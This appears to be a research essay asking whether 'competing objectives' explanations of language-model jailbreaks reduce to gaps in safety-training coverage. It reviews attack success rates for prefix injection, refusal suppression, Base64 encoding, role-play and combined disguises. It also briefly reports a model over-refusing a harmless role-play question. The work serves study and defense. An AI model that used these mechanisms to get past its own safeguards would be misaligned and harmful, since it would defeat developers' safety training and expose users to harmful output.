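# Do Competing-Objective Explanations of Jailbreaks Reduce to Generalization Gaps?

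## Two explanations of why jailbreaks work

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to give an on-topic answer to a request that its developers trained it to refuse. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two explanations of why jailbreaks work. In *competing objectives*, the prompt makes the model's training to produce likely text and follow instructions conflict with its training to refuse. In *mismatched generalization*, the prompt takes a form that the model can handle but that its safety training did not prepare it for. Researchers still classify jailbreaks this way, but the two causes may not be distinct, because an attack that exploits competing objectives may succeed only on prompts that safety training covered poorly.

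### What each stage of training rewards

Both explanations refer to the stages in which developers build a chat model. In the first stage, pretraining, the model processes a very large body of text, much of it from the internet, and learns to predict each token (a word or a piece of a word) from the tokens before it. The model scores better when it gives more probability to the token that actually came next, and nothing else affects the score, including whether the text is useful or dangerous. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) called this objective "misaligned" because predicting a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

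Instruction tuning comes next. To turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into the InstructGPT models, Ouyang and colleagues began with supervised fine-tuning. Contractors wrote good responses to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained the model to reproduce them. The score is still next-token probability, but on demonstrations of helpful behavior instead of web pages. For preference training, contractors then ranked four to nine responses to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a separate reward model to predict the rankings. They used reinforcement learning to push the chat model toward responses that the reward model scored highly. *Value Drifts* (2025) describes supervised fine-tuning followed by preference training as the usual order.

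For a prompt x and a response y, the reinforcement learning step maximizes the average value of

r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

Here r is the reward model's score, and π is the probability that the model in training gives to the response. π₀ is the probability that the *reference model*, the model as it was before this stage, gives to the same response. The subtracted term penalizes the new model for diverging from the reference model, and β sets the size of the penalty. For the main InstructGPT models, Ouyang and colleagues added a term that rewards the model for continuing to predict pretraining text well. The earlier stages therefore influence the later one through its objective.

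None of this necessarily teaches a model to refuse anything. Ouyang and colleagues saw that their criteria would conflict when a user asked for something harmful. They put helpfulness first during training, but told labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. *Suan* (2026) argues more generally that users can prefer responses with harmful content, so training on preferences may not make a model safe.

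Safety training, also called harmlessness training, teaches a model to refuse. Anthropic developed an early and influential version, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). The researchers gathered two separate sets of comparisons. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked the model for assistance and chose the better of two responses. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke bad behavior and marked the more harmful response. A preference model trained mainly on one set did much worse than chance on the other. A preference model trained on a mix of both learned to favor help in ordinary cases and a polite refusal in harmful ones.

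OpenAI's safety training for GPT-4 also rewarded the model both for refusing harmful requests and for not refusing a set of safe ones. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes classifiers that gave these rewards by checking each response against a written rubric. The second reward was meant to reduce unnecessary refusals, such as when an early version of GPT-4 declined to say where to find cheap cigarettes.

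Pretraining, instruction tuning and safety training do not always happen in sequence. *Constitutional AI* (2022) did follow that order, starting from a purely helpful model and adding harmlessness afterward. Bai and colleagues trained for helpfulness and harmlessness at once, and OpenAI put its safety prompts into the same reinforcement learning stage as its other prompts.

Practice has also changed since 2023. OpenAI used to train its models to separate prompts they should answer from prompts they should refuse. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) found that this boundary was brittle. OpenAI's o3 gave full technical details about igniting fireworks material when the question read like an engineering problem, but refused to give them when the wording hinted a little more at bad intent. Their replacement, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, scores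 the response instead. It multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, each between 0 and 1, so a plainly unsafe response scores zero however helpful it is.

### What counts as a jailbreak

Wei and colleagues define a jailbreak attack as submitting a modified prompt, P′, in an attempt to get an on-topic response to P, a request for something the developers trained the model to avoid. The attacker uses an ordinary chat interface and cannot access the model's weights or training data, change the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation), or rewrite earlier messages. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, similarly defines a jailbreak as a direct prompting attack meant to get around restrictions on a model's outputs. Both definitions include failed attempts, though people more often use the word for a prompt that works.

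Wei and colleagues labeled the responses by hand. They counted a refusal as a success for the defense, a harmful response that addressed the original request as a success for the attacker, and anything else as unclear, such as a bath bomb recipe in reply to a question about bombs. They did not grade the answers for accuracy or usefulness, although they remark that the successful ones often looked informative. Their percentages therefore measure how often refusal broke down, which is the right quantity for studying why jailbreaks work but a poor guide to how much damage an attacker could do.

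### How each cause would produce a jailbreak

Wei and colleagues define competing objectives as cases where a prompt puts the pretraining and instruction-following objectives at odds with the safety objective. The attacker writes a prompt that forces the model to choose between a response that safety training penalizes and one that the rest of its training penalizes heavily. Mismatched generalization occurs when an input lies outside the distribution of the safety training data but within the scope of the pretraining corpus. This definition involves no conflict between objectives. The model can respond, and nothing in its safety training applies.

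The main example of competing objectives is what Wei and colleagues call prefix injection, in which the attacker asks the model to begin its response with a cheerful, affirmative opening and then answer a harmful request. On their account, this works in two steps. First, the model writes the opening because that instruction is harmless by itself, and training penalizes refusing harmless instructions. Second, the model predicts what comes next from text that now includes the opening. Refusals very rarely follow enthusiastic agreement to help in the pretraining corpus, so pretraining weighs heavily against refusing after the opening, and the model goes on to answer.

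Refusal suppression relies more on instruction following. This attack doesn't dictate how the response begins, but it forbids apologies, disclaimers, and words common in refusals. Because the model is trained to follow instructions, these rules lower the probability of tokens that usually start a refusal, so tokens that start an answer become the most likely. Once an answer has begun, pretraining favors continuing it over abruptly reversing. Wei and colleagues interpret popular role-play jailbreaks the same way. Those prompts surround the request with dense instructions for playing an amoral character, and often ask the model to begin its reply with the character's name, which acts as a small affirmative opening.

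Wei and colleagues' main example of mismatched generalization uses Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The attacker encodes the harmful request and asks for an answer in the same code. Large models appear to learn Base64 well enough during pretraining to follow instructions written in it, but safety training probably contains no requests in such an unnatural form. If so, the model was never trained to refuse these prompts, and it responds as it would to any other instruction. Wei and colleagues also put other disguises in this class, including simple ciphers, sensitive words split into fragments, and translation into other languages. The class also covers undisguised requests, such as a harmful question buried among unrelated tasks or a demand for an unusual output format.

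This account was a hypothesis, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they could confirm it only indirectly because OpenAI and Anthropic had not published their training data. They used each proposed cause to design attacks, then altered the part of the attack that was supposed to make it work.

### The 2023 experiments

They tested 30 prompting methods, including a control in which the request was unchanged. The main targets were GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, with the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo for comparison. They ran the tests in late April and early May 2023, so the results describe models that developers have since replaced.

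The requests came in two sets. The first, a curated set of 32, combined all 16 harmful examples from OpenAI's GPT-4 report with 16 adapted from Anthropic's red-teaming, the practice of attacking one's own model to find its faults. These were hard targets because the companies had used such examples to inform their safety training. For the second set, Wei and colleagues had GPT-4 generate 500 harmful requests, then removed near-duplicates and any that GPT-4 or Claude v1.3 would answer without a jailbreak, which left 317. They did not look at this set until they had finished collecting data, and used it only to check the three strongest attacks.

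The table shows the share of the 32 curated requests that each model answered under the attacks most directly relevant to the two causes.

| Attack | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request unchanged | 3% | 0% | 3% |
| Affirmative opening | 22% | 0% | 28% |
| Neutral opening | 6% | 0% | 3% |
| Rules against refusal wording | 25% | 16% | 28% |
| The same rules inverted | 0% | 0% | 0% |
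| Base64 request and answer | 34% | 38% | 3% |
| Base64 request, no demand for an encoded answer | 9% | 0% | 0% |
| Plain request, Base64 answer | 6% | 3% | 0% |
| Affirmative opening, refusal rules and Base64 together | 56% | 66% | 0% |
| The same, with style rules, imitation of a website and formatting rules | 94% | 81% | 3% |

The comparisons with altered ingredients are the best evidence for competing objectives. Asking a model to open with a plain greeting is as harmless as asking for an affirmative opening, yet the greeting worked far less often on GPT-4. Inverting the rules about refusal wording, so that they invited apologies and disclaimers, removed that attack's effect entirely. An attack's success seems to depend on what text its instructions make likely next, as the explanation predicts. But each percentage rests on only 32 requests. On GPT-4, the affirmative opening succeeded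 on seven requests and the greeting on two, while on Claude v1.3 both failed every time. The result for refusal suppression on GPT-4, eight successes against none, is harder to attribute to chance. These comparisons also do not rule out the simpler explanation that safety training had prepared GPT-4 for harmful requests that ask for a greeting but not for ones that ask for an enthusiastic yes.

The most telling evidence for mismatched generalization comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo. Base64 attacks almost always failed on it because it could not understand them. Under the full Base64 attack, 91% of its responses were unclear, and it could not answer a harmless test question either. GPT-4 was vulnerable because it could read Base64. An affirmative opening requires no such skill, and it worked about as well on GPT-3.5 Turbo as on the stronger GPT-4.

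The models also differed in their vulnerability to role-play. The best role-play prompt succeeded on 97% of requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo, 75% with GPT-4 and none with Claude v1.3. Wei and colleagues report that no role-play attack succeeded on Claude, though their tables show a 9% success rate for one variant that also asked for a rant. They cite evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role-play. If so, the training worked but went too far, because Claude also failed to answer a harmless question about unicorns under two of the four role-play prompts. Splitting sensitive words into fragments still succeeded on 59% of requests to Claude, and hiding the request among unrelated tasks succeeded on 47%. For each of the 32 requests, at least one attack worked on Claude v1.3 and at least one on GPT-4.

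The strongest attacks remained effective on the 317 unseen requests. The best combination for GPT-4 succeeded on 93% of them with that model and 87% with Claude v1.3. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), attacks of this kind have since become more difficult, though users can still sometimes get harmful outputs by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps.

### Where the two causes overlap

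Mismatched generalization does not fully explain the Base64 results, because an unfamiliar input was usually not enough on GPT-4. Encoding the request alone worked for 9% of requests, and also demanding an encoded answer raised the figure to 34%. Wei and colleagues explain the gain by saying that the words a model has already produced influence whether it refuses, and they note that prefix injection exploits the same property. By this account, Base64, their leading example of mismatched generalization, succeeds on GPT-4 mostly through the mechanism behind prefix injection, their leading example of competing objectives. They also judge encoded input to be more important than encoded output, but when they tested each alone, encoded input worked for three requests on GPT-4 and encoded output for two, while on Claude v1.3 encoded output worked for more.

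A request for output in JSON, a data format, also fits both explanations. Wei and colleagues list it among the requests that safety training fails to cover. They also test it as a form of style injection, an attack they derive from competing objectives, reasoning that a model is unlikely to give its professionally worded refusals in a constrained style. The 34% success rate on GPT-4 does not favor either explanation.

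Combining techniques makes it even harder to assign each success to one cause. On Claude v1.3, the affirmative opening alone succeeded on no requests, the refusal rules on five and Base64 on twelve. The three together succeeded on 21. At least four requests therefore failed with each technique alone but succeeded with the combination, and there is no obvious way to attribute those four successes to a single cause.

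Later writers have kept the distinction, though their accounts often show the two classes overlapping. NIST adopts it for handwritten jailbreaks, placing role-play and style rules under competing objectives and encodings and translation under mismatched generalization. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) keeps both classes but adds two more, for adversarial robustness and mixed attacks. *Speak Out of Turn* (2024), which studies attacks spread over several turns, explains the same attack both ways. Following instructions from turn to turn is a kind of helpfulness that competes with harmlessness, and long conversations are rare in safety training data.

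Two papers show how the terms have settled. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) describes competing objectives as a matter of degree, in which the attacker strongly stimulates helpfulness and safety constraints become weaker by comparison. An attacker might do this by claiming that the request is for research or education. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) describes mismatched generalization as the use of inputs that safety training covered poorly. The two explanations may overlap, since a constraint that gives way under pressure might be one that training covered poorly.

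The answer matters for defense because developers can try to fill a hole in the data, but Wei and colleagues trace competing objectives to the training objective itself. A *coverage gap* is a context that safety training does not reach. The *reduction thesis* is the claim that every jailbreak explained by competing objectives is explained by a coverage gap, so the conflict between objectives decides the outcome only where safety training is missing. Is the thesis true, and is it still informative once "reach" is defined precisely?

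## What it means for safety training to cover a context

Whether the reduction thesis is true depends on what "cover" means, and the word has at least four senses. A prompt has *data coverage* if the safety data contained it or a near copy. It has *distributional coverage* if it had at least an appreciable chance of entering the safety data, given how the developers collected that data. It has *representational coverage* if the model's internal state on it resembles the model's state on the harmful prompts it learned to refuse. It has *behavioral coverage* if the model refuses it.

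### Checking each sense

Even with access to the training data, checking data coverage requires a measure of distance to decide what counts as a "near copy." *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2024) reported that models often answer harmful requests they would normally refuse when the requests are reworded in the past tense. Refusal training carried over better to other languages than to the past tense, even though translation replaces nearly all of the words and a change of tense keeps most of them. The paper's hypothesis is that models represent the same idea similarly across languages but must represent different tenses differently. If so, similarity of wording is the wrong measure of distance for checking coverage.

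*Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) found that two GPT-4-series models refused more than 94% of prompts overall, but for about a third of the prompts they refused, they failed to refuse at least one slightly altered version with the same meaning. If the original prompts were in the safety data, a loose definition of "near copy" would count the altered versions as covered even though they worked as attacks. A definition strict enough to exclude them would limit data coverage to little more than the exact prompts in the dataset.

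Distributional coverage treats the dataset as a sample from a wider process. WildJailbreak, a public safety dataset, pairs refusals with harmful requests rewritten using two to seven randomly chosen jailbreak tactics. It has 82,728 of these examples, according to *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026). A particular set of tactics may have had a fair chance of being sampled but never come up. Any exact prompt has a tiny probability, so the analyst has to group prompts into kinds, and whether a context is covered depends on the grouping and on which training prompts count. For example, demands about how a reply should begin may be common in instruction-following data but rare next to harmful requests.

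Representational coverage compares internal states instead of texts, but a model has more than one relevant internal state. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* identified two directions in a model's internal activity, one for harmfulness and one for refusal. Pushing the activity along the harmfulness direction could make a model interpret a harmless instruction as harmful. Pushing it along the refusal direction tended to produce a refusal without reversing the model's judgment of harm. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two directions diverge most in the late layers, according to *HARC* (2026). *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared harmful requests with the same kind of request plus an adversarial suffix, a string optimized to break refusal. In Llama-2-7B-chat, the two groups clustered together at the fourth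 block and had separated by the thirty-first. An attack prompt can therefore resemble the harmful prompts used in safety training at an early layer but not at a later one.

Behavioral coverage is the easiest kind to test, but it is weak evidence of what safety training did, because a refusal may not come from safety training. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) put 200 harmful requests to three base models, which had not gone through instruction tuning or safety training. The Qwen model refused 97.5% of them, the LLaMA model 47.5% and the Ministral model 29.5%, possibly because their pretraining data included safety examples.

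A refusal also doesn't show that the model noticed the harm. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) disguised harmful and harmless requests by replacing letters with lookalike characters. Llama-3.1-8B refused 92% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones in plain text, but 99% of each when they were disguised. Mistral-7B refused 38% of harmful requests in plain text and 91% in disguise, so by the behavioral standard the disguised requests are better covered than the plain ones. Zhang and colleagues also put undisguised text into the template that announces the encoding. On two of the four models tested, the template did more than the lookalike characters to stop refusals from tracking harm.

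### Covering a prompt and covering a response

All four senses are stated in terms of prompts. But a model writes its response one token at a time, and it could stop and refuse at any token. Each token therefore has its own context, made up of the prompt and whatever the model has written so far. *Prompt coverage* concerns only the first context, before the response begins, while *response coverage* concerns all the later ones.

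Safety training can cover a prompt without covering how the response continues. If every refusal in the training data begins at the first word of the response, the data contains examples of declining a harmful request but none of stopping after agreeing to help. Researchers call the result shallow alignment. A prompt that demands that the response open with agreement puts the model past the point where the training data shows refusals, so training may cover the prompt but not the text that follows the opening.

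The theory of preference training has a formal version of this idea. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) uses a condition called global coverage, under which some constant C satisfies

π(y | x) / μ(y | x) ≤ C

for every response y and every prompt x that has positive probability in training. Here π(y | x) is the probability that a model gives to the response, and μ(y | x) is the probability of that response in the training data. If a model might produce a response that the data almost never contain, the ratio becomes very large. The condition therefore concerns responses, and prompts outside the training distribution do not enter into it. The paper shows that methods that learn from a fixed set of comparisons need this strong condition. Reinforcement learning that samples fresh responses during training needs only a local version, which requires the reference model to cover models close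 to itself. The local version sets no such limit for models far from the reference model.

In the opposite case, the prompt is unfamiliar but the response is familiar. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs separately. When prompts were transformed in ways that were absent from the input filter's training, the output filter did better than on the ordinary test set. One explanation the paper offers is that the answers to those prompts were still within the output filter's training distribution. A Base64 request answered in plain English is a similar case. Demanding an encoded answer as well makes the response unfamiliar too, which may be why that demand made attacks on GPT-4 so much more effective in 2023.

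### Five cases

The table applies each sense to five kinds of prompt. The refusal figures for the first four come from Wei and colleagues' 2023 tests on 32 curated requests. The last row uses a 2026 experiment on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model.

| Prompt | In the safety data? | Likely under the training distribution? | Represented like trained harmful prompts? | Refused? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
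| Plain harmful request | Yes, or a near copy | Yes | Yes, in general | GPT-4 94%, Claude v1.3 100% |
| Same request with a demanded opening | The request, yes; the whole prompt, unknown | Depends on how often training paired the two | Unknown | GPT-4 78%, Claude v1.3 100% |
| Same request in Base64 | Probably not | Probably not | Only if the model can read it | GPT-4 88%, Claude v1.3 97% |
| Same request in a role-play template used in training | The template, yes | Yes | Probably, though perhaps because of the template | Claude v1.3 91–100% |
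| Two individually trained disguises combined | Each part, yes; the combination, no | Depends on whether training sampled combinations | Unknown | gpt-oss-20b often failed |

A prompt that demands a particular opening combines a harmful request with a harmless instruction about the first few words. Safety and instruction training very probably included both parts. A defender of the reduction thesis will point out that training may have lacked the combination, while a critic will reply that the model had been trained on both parts and still had to choose between them. Nobody outside the companies can check the 2023 data. Even if they could, the two sides would still disagree, because one judges coverage by the combination and the other by its separate parts.

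The senses of coverage differ most for Base64. When only the request was encoded, GPT-4 refused 28 of the 32 requests and Claude v1.3 refused 31. If Wei and colleagues are right that the safety data probably contained nothing like this, most of those refusals occurred without data coverage. Either safety training generalized to the encoding or the models were refusing Base64 regardless of what the request said, and refusal rates on harmful requests alone cannot distinguish these explanations.

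GPT-3.5 Turbo could not read Base64 in 2023, and neither could any of the four 7–8-billion-parameter models that Zhang and colleagues tested. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) dropped Llama-3.1-8B from its Base64 test because the model could not read the encoding. On two larger Qwen models, about a fifth of the responses to 150 encoded harmful prompts passed the study's threshold for harmfulness. So the same gap in safety data can be harmless in a small model but a weakness in a larger one.

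Claude v1.3's failure on the harmless unicorn question suggests that it had learned to refuse the role-play template as much as harmful requests, so the role-play case may not show the full agreement it appears to.

The evidence on combined disguises comes from *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, in which Shida, Imai and Kansa combined three familiar techniques that they describe as having little effect individually. The attack success rate was 14.3% for one technique alone and 71.4% for all three together, and one of the pairs also reached 71.4%. The study used ten prompts in each of seven categories of harm, but its breakdown reports the two rates as one and five categories out of seven, so the result is less precise than the decimals suggest. The breakdown gives no separate results for the other two techniques alone.

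Shida, Imai and Kansa conclude that the model had learned to handle each technique but not the combination. They inferred both parts of this claim from the model's behavior, without examining its training data. They also suggest a different explanation, that several demanding tasks at once use up the capacity the model needs to keep its instructions in order of priority. Training on enough combinations should close a coverage gap, but an overloaded model might still fail.

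### Why refusal cannot be the measure

In the behavioral sense, a context is covered only if the model refuses in it. Every successful jailbreak is therefore a coverage gap by definition, and the reduction thesis follows. The same reasoning would apply even if the model had complied because of an unlucky random sample, and it does not help predict which attacks will succeed or what training would stop them. A supporter of competing objectives could similarly define "pressure to help" as whatever outweighed refusal, which would make every jailbreak a conflict.

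This triviality can return even when an author has another sense in mind. Someone sees that an attack worked, infers that the prompt must have been outside the training distribution, and then uses that inference to explain why the attack worked. To avoid this circularity, researchers have to decide how to measure coverage before they know the outcome. They must say which data count, what makes two contexts similar and how much similarity is enough, then score failed attacks by the same rule as successful ones. The measure must also allow for an attack that succeeds in a covered context, because otherwise no experiment could count against the thesis.

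Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, built a measure of coverage for a much simpler problem. They trained small language models on artificial tasks in which, for example, three input symbols determine one output. Two fragments of input count as equivalent if swapping one for the other preserves the output in at least k contexts in the training data and changes it in none. An input is covered if a chain of such swaps can reach it from a training example, which an algorithm can determine from the dataset alone. Accuracy on uncovered inputs stayed at chance, about 1 in 50. Accuracy on covered inputs rose with k, and at low k it improved slowly even after long training.

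When applied by analogy to combined disguises, this definition can count a combination as covered even if it never appears in the safety data. Suppose the data include many requests both in plain form and in disguise A, with the same correct response each time, and also include requests in disguise B. The data then support adding disguise A without changing the response, so adding it to a request already in disguise B produces a covered combination. If gpt-oss-20b had training data of this kind, the compound attack succeeded inside coverage by this definition, but in a gap by a definition that requires the exact combination. The analogy cannot decide between these definitions because chat prompts have no fixed slots like those in the artificial tasks, but it shows why it matters to choose one in advance.

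Coverage comes in degrees, so the choice has to include a threshold. The number k is one scale for measuring it. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) uses another, a continuous measure that ranges from sampling trained parts evenly to leaving some arrangements out of training entirely.

In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested a score that comes close to measuring representational coverage. They trained it to separate harmful from safe prompts using a model's internal attention patterns, without using jailbreak prompts, and froze it before testing. They then gave Llama-3.1-8B 100 harmful requests, first in plain form and then inside jailbreak wrappers. The number of harmful responses rose from 5 to 27 with the wrappers. Among the wrapped requests, a successful attack had a higher harmfulness score than a failed one only about 22% of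 the time. This fits the idea that attacks succeed where the model's recognition of harm is weak.

The fit is far from perfect. Luo and colleagues set a threshold that would flag about 5% of harmless prompts. Of the 27 successful attacks, 23 scored below it, but so did 42 of the 73 failures. The other four successes scored above it, which makes them candidates for jailbreaks in a covered context, at that threshold. They also trained a second readout directly on which attacks had succeeded, and it ranked successes above failures 93% of the time. That readout predicts jailbreaks much better, but using it as a measure of coverage would make the explanation circular again, because it was trained on the outcomes that coverage is supposed to explain.

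### A map of training domains

Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues make the most explicit attempt to separate the two causes by coverage in *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*. They picture training as a map of responses, each scored from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and for harmfulness. The largest region contains all the pretraining text. Within it are the helpful and harmful domains, which contain the responses that the preference dataset classifies as helpful or harmful. They place competing objectives in the overlap of these two domains, where a response is both, and mismatched generalization in the part of the pretraining region that the preference data leave out.

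If the map is right, the reduction thesis is false, because the map places conflicts inside the preference data and generalization failures outside it. But this placement follows from how Peláez-González and colleagues define the regions. They did not locate known jailbreaks in a preference dataset and find the conflict attacks in the overlap. It is also unclear how they could, since the regions contain responses and an attacker supplies a prompt. A dataset may include a harmful answer to a plain question but no prompt resembling the role-play that later elicits the same answer.

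Peláez-González and colleagues sort actual attacks mostly by how the prompt works. In their scheme, a prompt exploits competing objectives if it combines a request that the model would normally reject with a second objective that leads the model to accept it. This definition leaves open whether the preference data contained such prompts. Their treatment of affirmative openings also fits the map poorly. If an attacker can write the opening directly into the model's output, they call the result "output mismatched generalization", even though the harmful prompt itself may be in the alignment data. Wei and colleagues put an opening that the user merely asks for under competing objectives. In both attacks the model continues from text that already agrees to help, but the first classification is based on response coverage and the second on the conflict that led the model to produce that text.

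Other definitions can reverse the classification. *A frame for thinking about adversarial attacks vs jailbreaks*, a short online post, divides attacks into those that exploit a model's particular circuitry and those that exploit training's failure to specify the desired behavior everywhere. A user who asks for dangerous instructions because someone has threatened their life presents a conflict of values, but the post classifies this as a generalization attack. It puts Base64, the standard example of mismatched generalization, in the circuitry group.

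Peláez-González and colleagues add a third weakness, lack of robustness, for parts of the harmful domain where the data contain too few examples. The boundary between this and mismatched generalization, where there are no examples, is hard to defend because a model may behave much the same with three examples as with none. Chang and colleagues make a similar point about rare combinations, which can be nominally in-distribution but have so little support that they are outside coverage in practice. The overlap on the map may also be thinly sampled, in which case a jailbreak there involves both a conflict and a shortage of data. Peláez-González and colleagues likewise attribute successful attacks to "domain blind spots", regions that training regularized or represented poorly. The map would count as evidence against the reduction thesis only if someone found requests in the overlap that training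 covered densely, by a measure chosen beforehand, and showed that jailbreaks still succeed on them.

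## The argument that every conflict is a coverage gap

No published paper or forum post appears to argue for the reduction thesis from start to finish, but different writers hold different parts of the argument. Put together, the parts make four steps:

1. In a jailbreak that works by competing objectives (a conflict jailbreak, for short), the model answers a request of a kind that it refuses when a user asks plainly.
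2. Where safety training covers a context, refusal wins.
3. So safety training did not cover the context in which the jailbreak succeeded.
4. The lack of coverage explains the success, and the conflict between objectives adds nothing to the explanation.

The argument depends mainly on premise 2. If refusal wins in every covered context and the model did not refuse, then the context was not covered. Premise 1 helps locate the gap, because safety training worked on the plain request and so the failure must come from whatever the attacker added. Step 4 is easy to confuse with step 3, but it is a separate claim and needs its own defense.

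### A demanded opening, step by step

In the 2023 tests by Wei and colleagues, GPT-4 refused 30 of the 32 curated requests when asked plainly. It answered seven when the prompt also demanded an enthusiastic opening, so it must have refused at least five of those seven when asked plainly. This is the pattern in premise 1. By premise 2, GPT-4 would have refused again if safety training had covered harmful requests that come with such a demand. It answered, so by step 3 that context fell in a coverage gap.

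Training could fail to cover some prompts or some responses. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) explains why reinforcement learning is unlikely to close a gap in response coverage. A model that has learned to refuse from the first word almost never produces a harmful opening, so training can almost never penalize what would come after it.

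According to Step 4, this gap is the whole explanation. The best argument for it compares the two prompts. GPT-4's training to follow instructions also favored answering the plain request, yet GPT-4 refused it. If the pull toward answering is the same in both cases and only coverage differs, then coverage explains the different responses. But the pull may be stronger with the opening, which on Wei and colleagues' account makes an answer a much more likely continuation. The prompts would then differ in both coverage and pull, and comparing them could not show which one mattered.

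### Three conclusions of different strength

The argument can support a weak, a middling or a strong conclusion, depending on how many of its steps hold.

| Conclusion | What it claims | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Coextension | Every conflict jailbreak is also a coverage gap | Premises 1 and 2, which give step 3 |
| Explanatory reduction | The gap explains the success, and the conflict adds nothing | Coextension and step 4 |
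| Elimination | Researchers should stop talking about conflict | Explanatory reduction, and a further premise that the idea of conflict has no other use |

The reduction thesis is a claim about explanation, so showing that conflicts and coverage gaps occur in the same cases is not enough to establish it. Suppose cars go over a cliff only where the guardrail is missing. The missing guardrail partly explains each accident, but it does not explain why the car left the road.

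An experiment by Qi and colleagues supports the same point with language models. They gave 330 harmful instructions to the base version of Llama-2-7B, which had no safety training, and 68.6% of its responses were harmful. When they started each response with the words "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1%. Safety training cannot explain the drop, because the model had none. They attribute it to pretraining, where text that begins as a refusal rarely goes on to fulfill the request. This is the reverse of a jailbreak, but it shows that what a model does in a coverage gap depends on other influences. Step 3 therefore leaves open why the model answered.

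A defender of step 4 can fairly reply that if safety training exerts no pressure after the demanded opening, the model's tendency to produce likely text does not conflict with anything. Step 4 would then be right about conflict, but the gap would not fully explain the answer, because that tendency also contributes to it. The dispute depends on whether safety training still pushes toward refusal in the contexts where the model answers instead.

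Even if every conflict can be reduced to a coverage gap, that is not enough reason to drop the idea of conflict. Physicists explain temperature by the motion of molecules and still use the term. Wei and colleagues used the idea of conflict to design attacks, several of which worked. Looking for gaps in safety training would not have led them to ask the model to begin its reply cheerfully.

### How close existing work comes

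The forum post *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* comes closest to stating step 3. It describes every jailbreak as a prompt that is out of distribution for safety training, and it lists role-play alongside Base64 and the past tense without treating conflict as a separate category. But it uses "out of distribution" broadly and gives no way to measure it, which risks the circularity of inferring a gap from a successful attack. Beyond claiming a gap, the post argues that the model learned a narrow substitute for the rule its developers intended, and that this substitute fails when the distribution shifts.

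One commenter on the post disagreed about the cause, arguing that some role-play prompts replace the assistant with a different character and leave the assistant's own values intact. Other prompts, in the commenter's view, deceive the assistant with a story that would justify helping if it were true. Both explanations are compatible with the prompt being out of distribution, so a reader could accept that conflicts and coverage gaps occur in the same cases here and still deny that the conflicts can be explained as coverage gaps.

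In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) describe the same prompt as both out-of-distribution and using competing objectives. They studied an attack called Skeleton Key, which uses a competing objective by asking the model to attach a warning to harmful content instead of refusing. To make an out-of-distribution variant, they added another competing objective, a demand for an affirmative opening. "Out-of-distribution" here means different from the attacks shown to a separate filter that screens prompts, so the label is not direct evidence about the chat model's safety training. The results still suggest that novelty alone is not enough for an attack to succeed. After seeing one example of each of six attack strategies, the best filter reduced attack success by an average of 99.6% on the same strategies and 93.6% on the new variants, so most of the out-of-distribution prompts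 that would otherwise have worked failed.

Work on shallow alignment comes closest to step 4. Qi and colleagues trace many vulnerabilities to shallow alignment, and *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) holds that nearly all recently proposed jailbreaks exploit it. Both attribute many attacks to one kind of missing training, but neither shows that conflict is irrelevant. Qi and colleagues argue that after the first few tokens, a safety-trained model behaves much like the model it came from, so their explanation of the affirmative opening still relies on the model's tendency to produce likely text.

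Wei and colleagues reject the idea that competing objectives reduce to generalization gaps. They write that the root cause of competing objectives is probably "the optimization objective rather than the dataset or model size". Their example is the InstructGPT objective, which includes a reference-model penalty and a pretraining term. Both apply even during safety training, so a trade-off can exist in contexts that the training covers. This is a good reason to expect conflict in those contexts, but it does not show that the conflict ever stops the model from refusing.

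The philosopher Millière (2025) rejects step 4 most directly, in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*. He argues that many jailbreaks exploit situations in which a model cannot satisfy two of its norms at once, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. He grants that a far-fetched story takes a harmful request outside the distribution of typical harmful requests, but he thinks this "merely facilitates" the attack and the conflict causes the failure. He therefore accepts something like coextension but denies that the gap explains the failure.

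Millière's reasons are that a far-fetched story is usually not enough by itself for an attack to succeed, and that some successful attacks use plausible stories. If a student really did need someone to argue an offensive position in a practice debate, helping would still conflict with avoiding harm. His examples of successful attacks on DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model released in early 2025, show that such prompts work, but not whether they work because they create a conflict or because they are unfamiliar. Testing that would require comparing equally unusual prompts that differ only in whether they create a conflict.

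### What the comparison with a plain request shows

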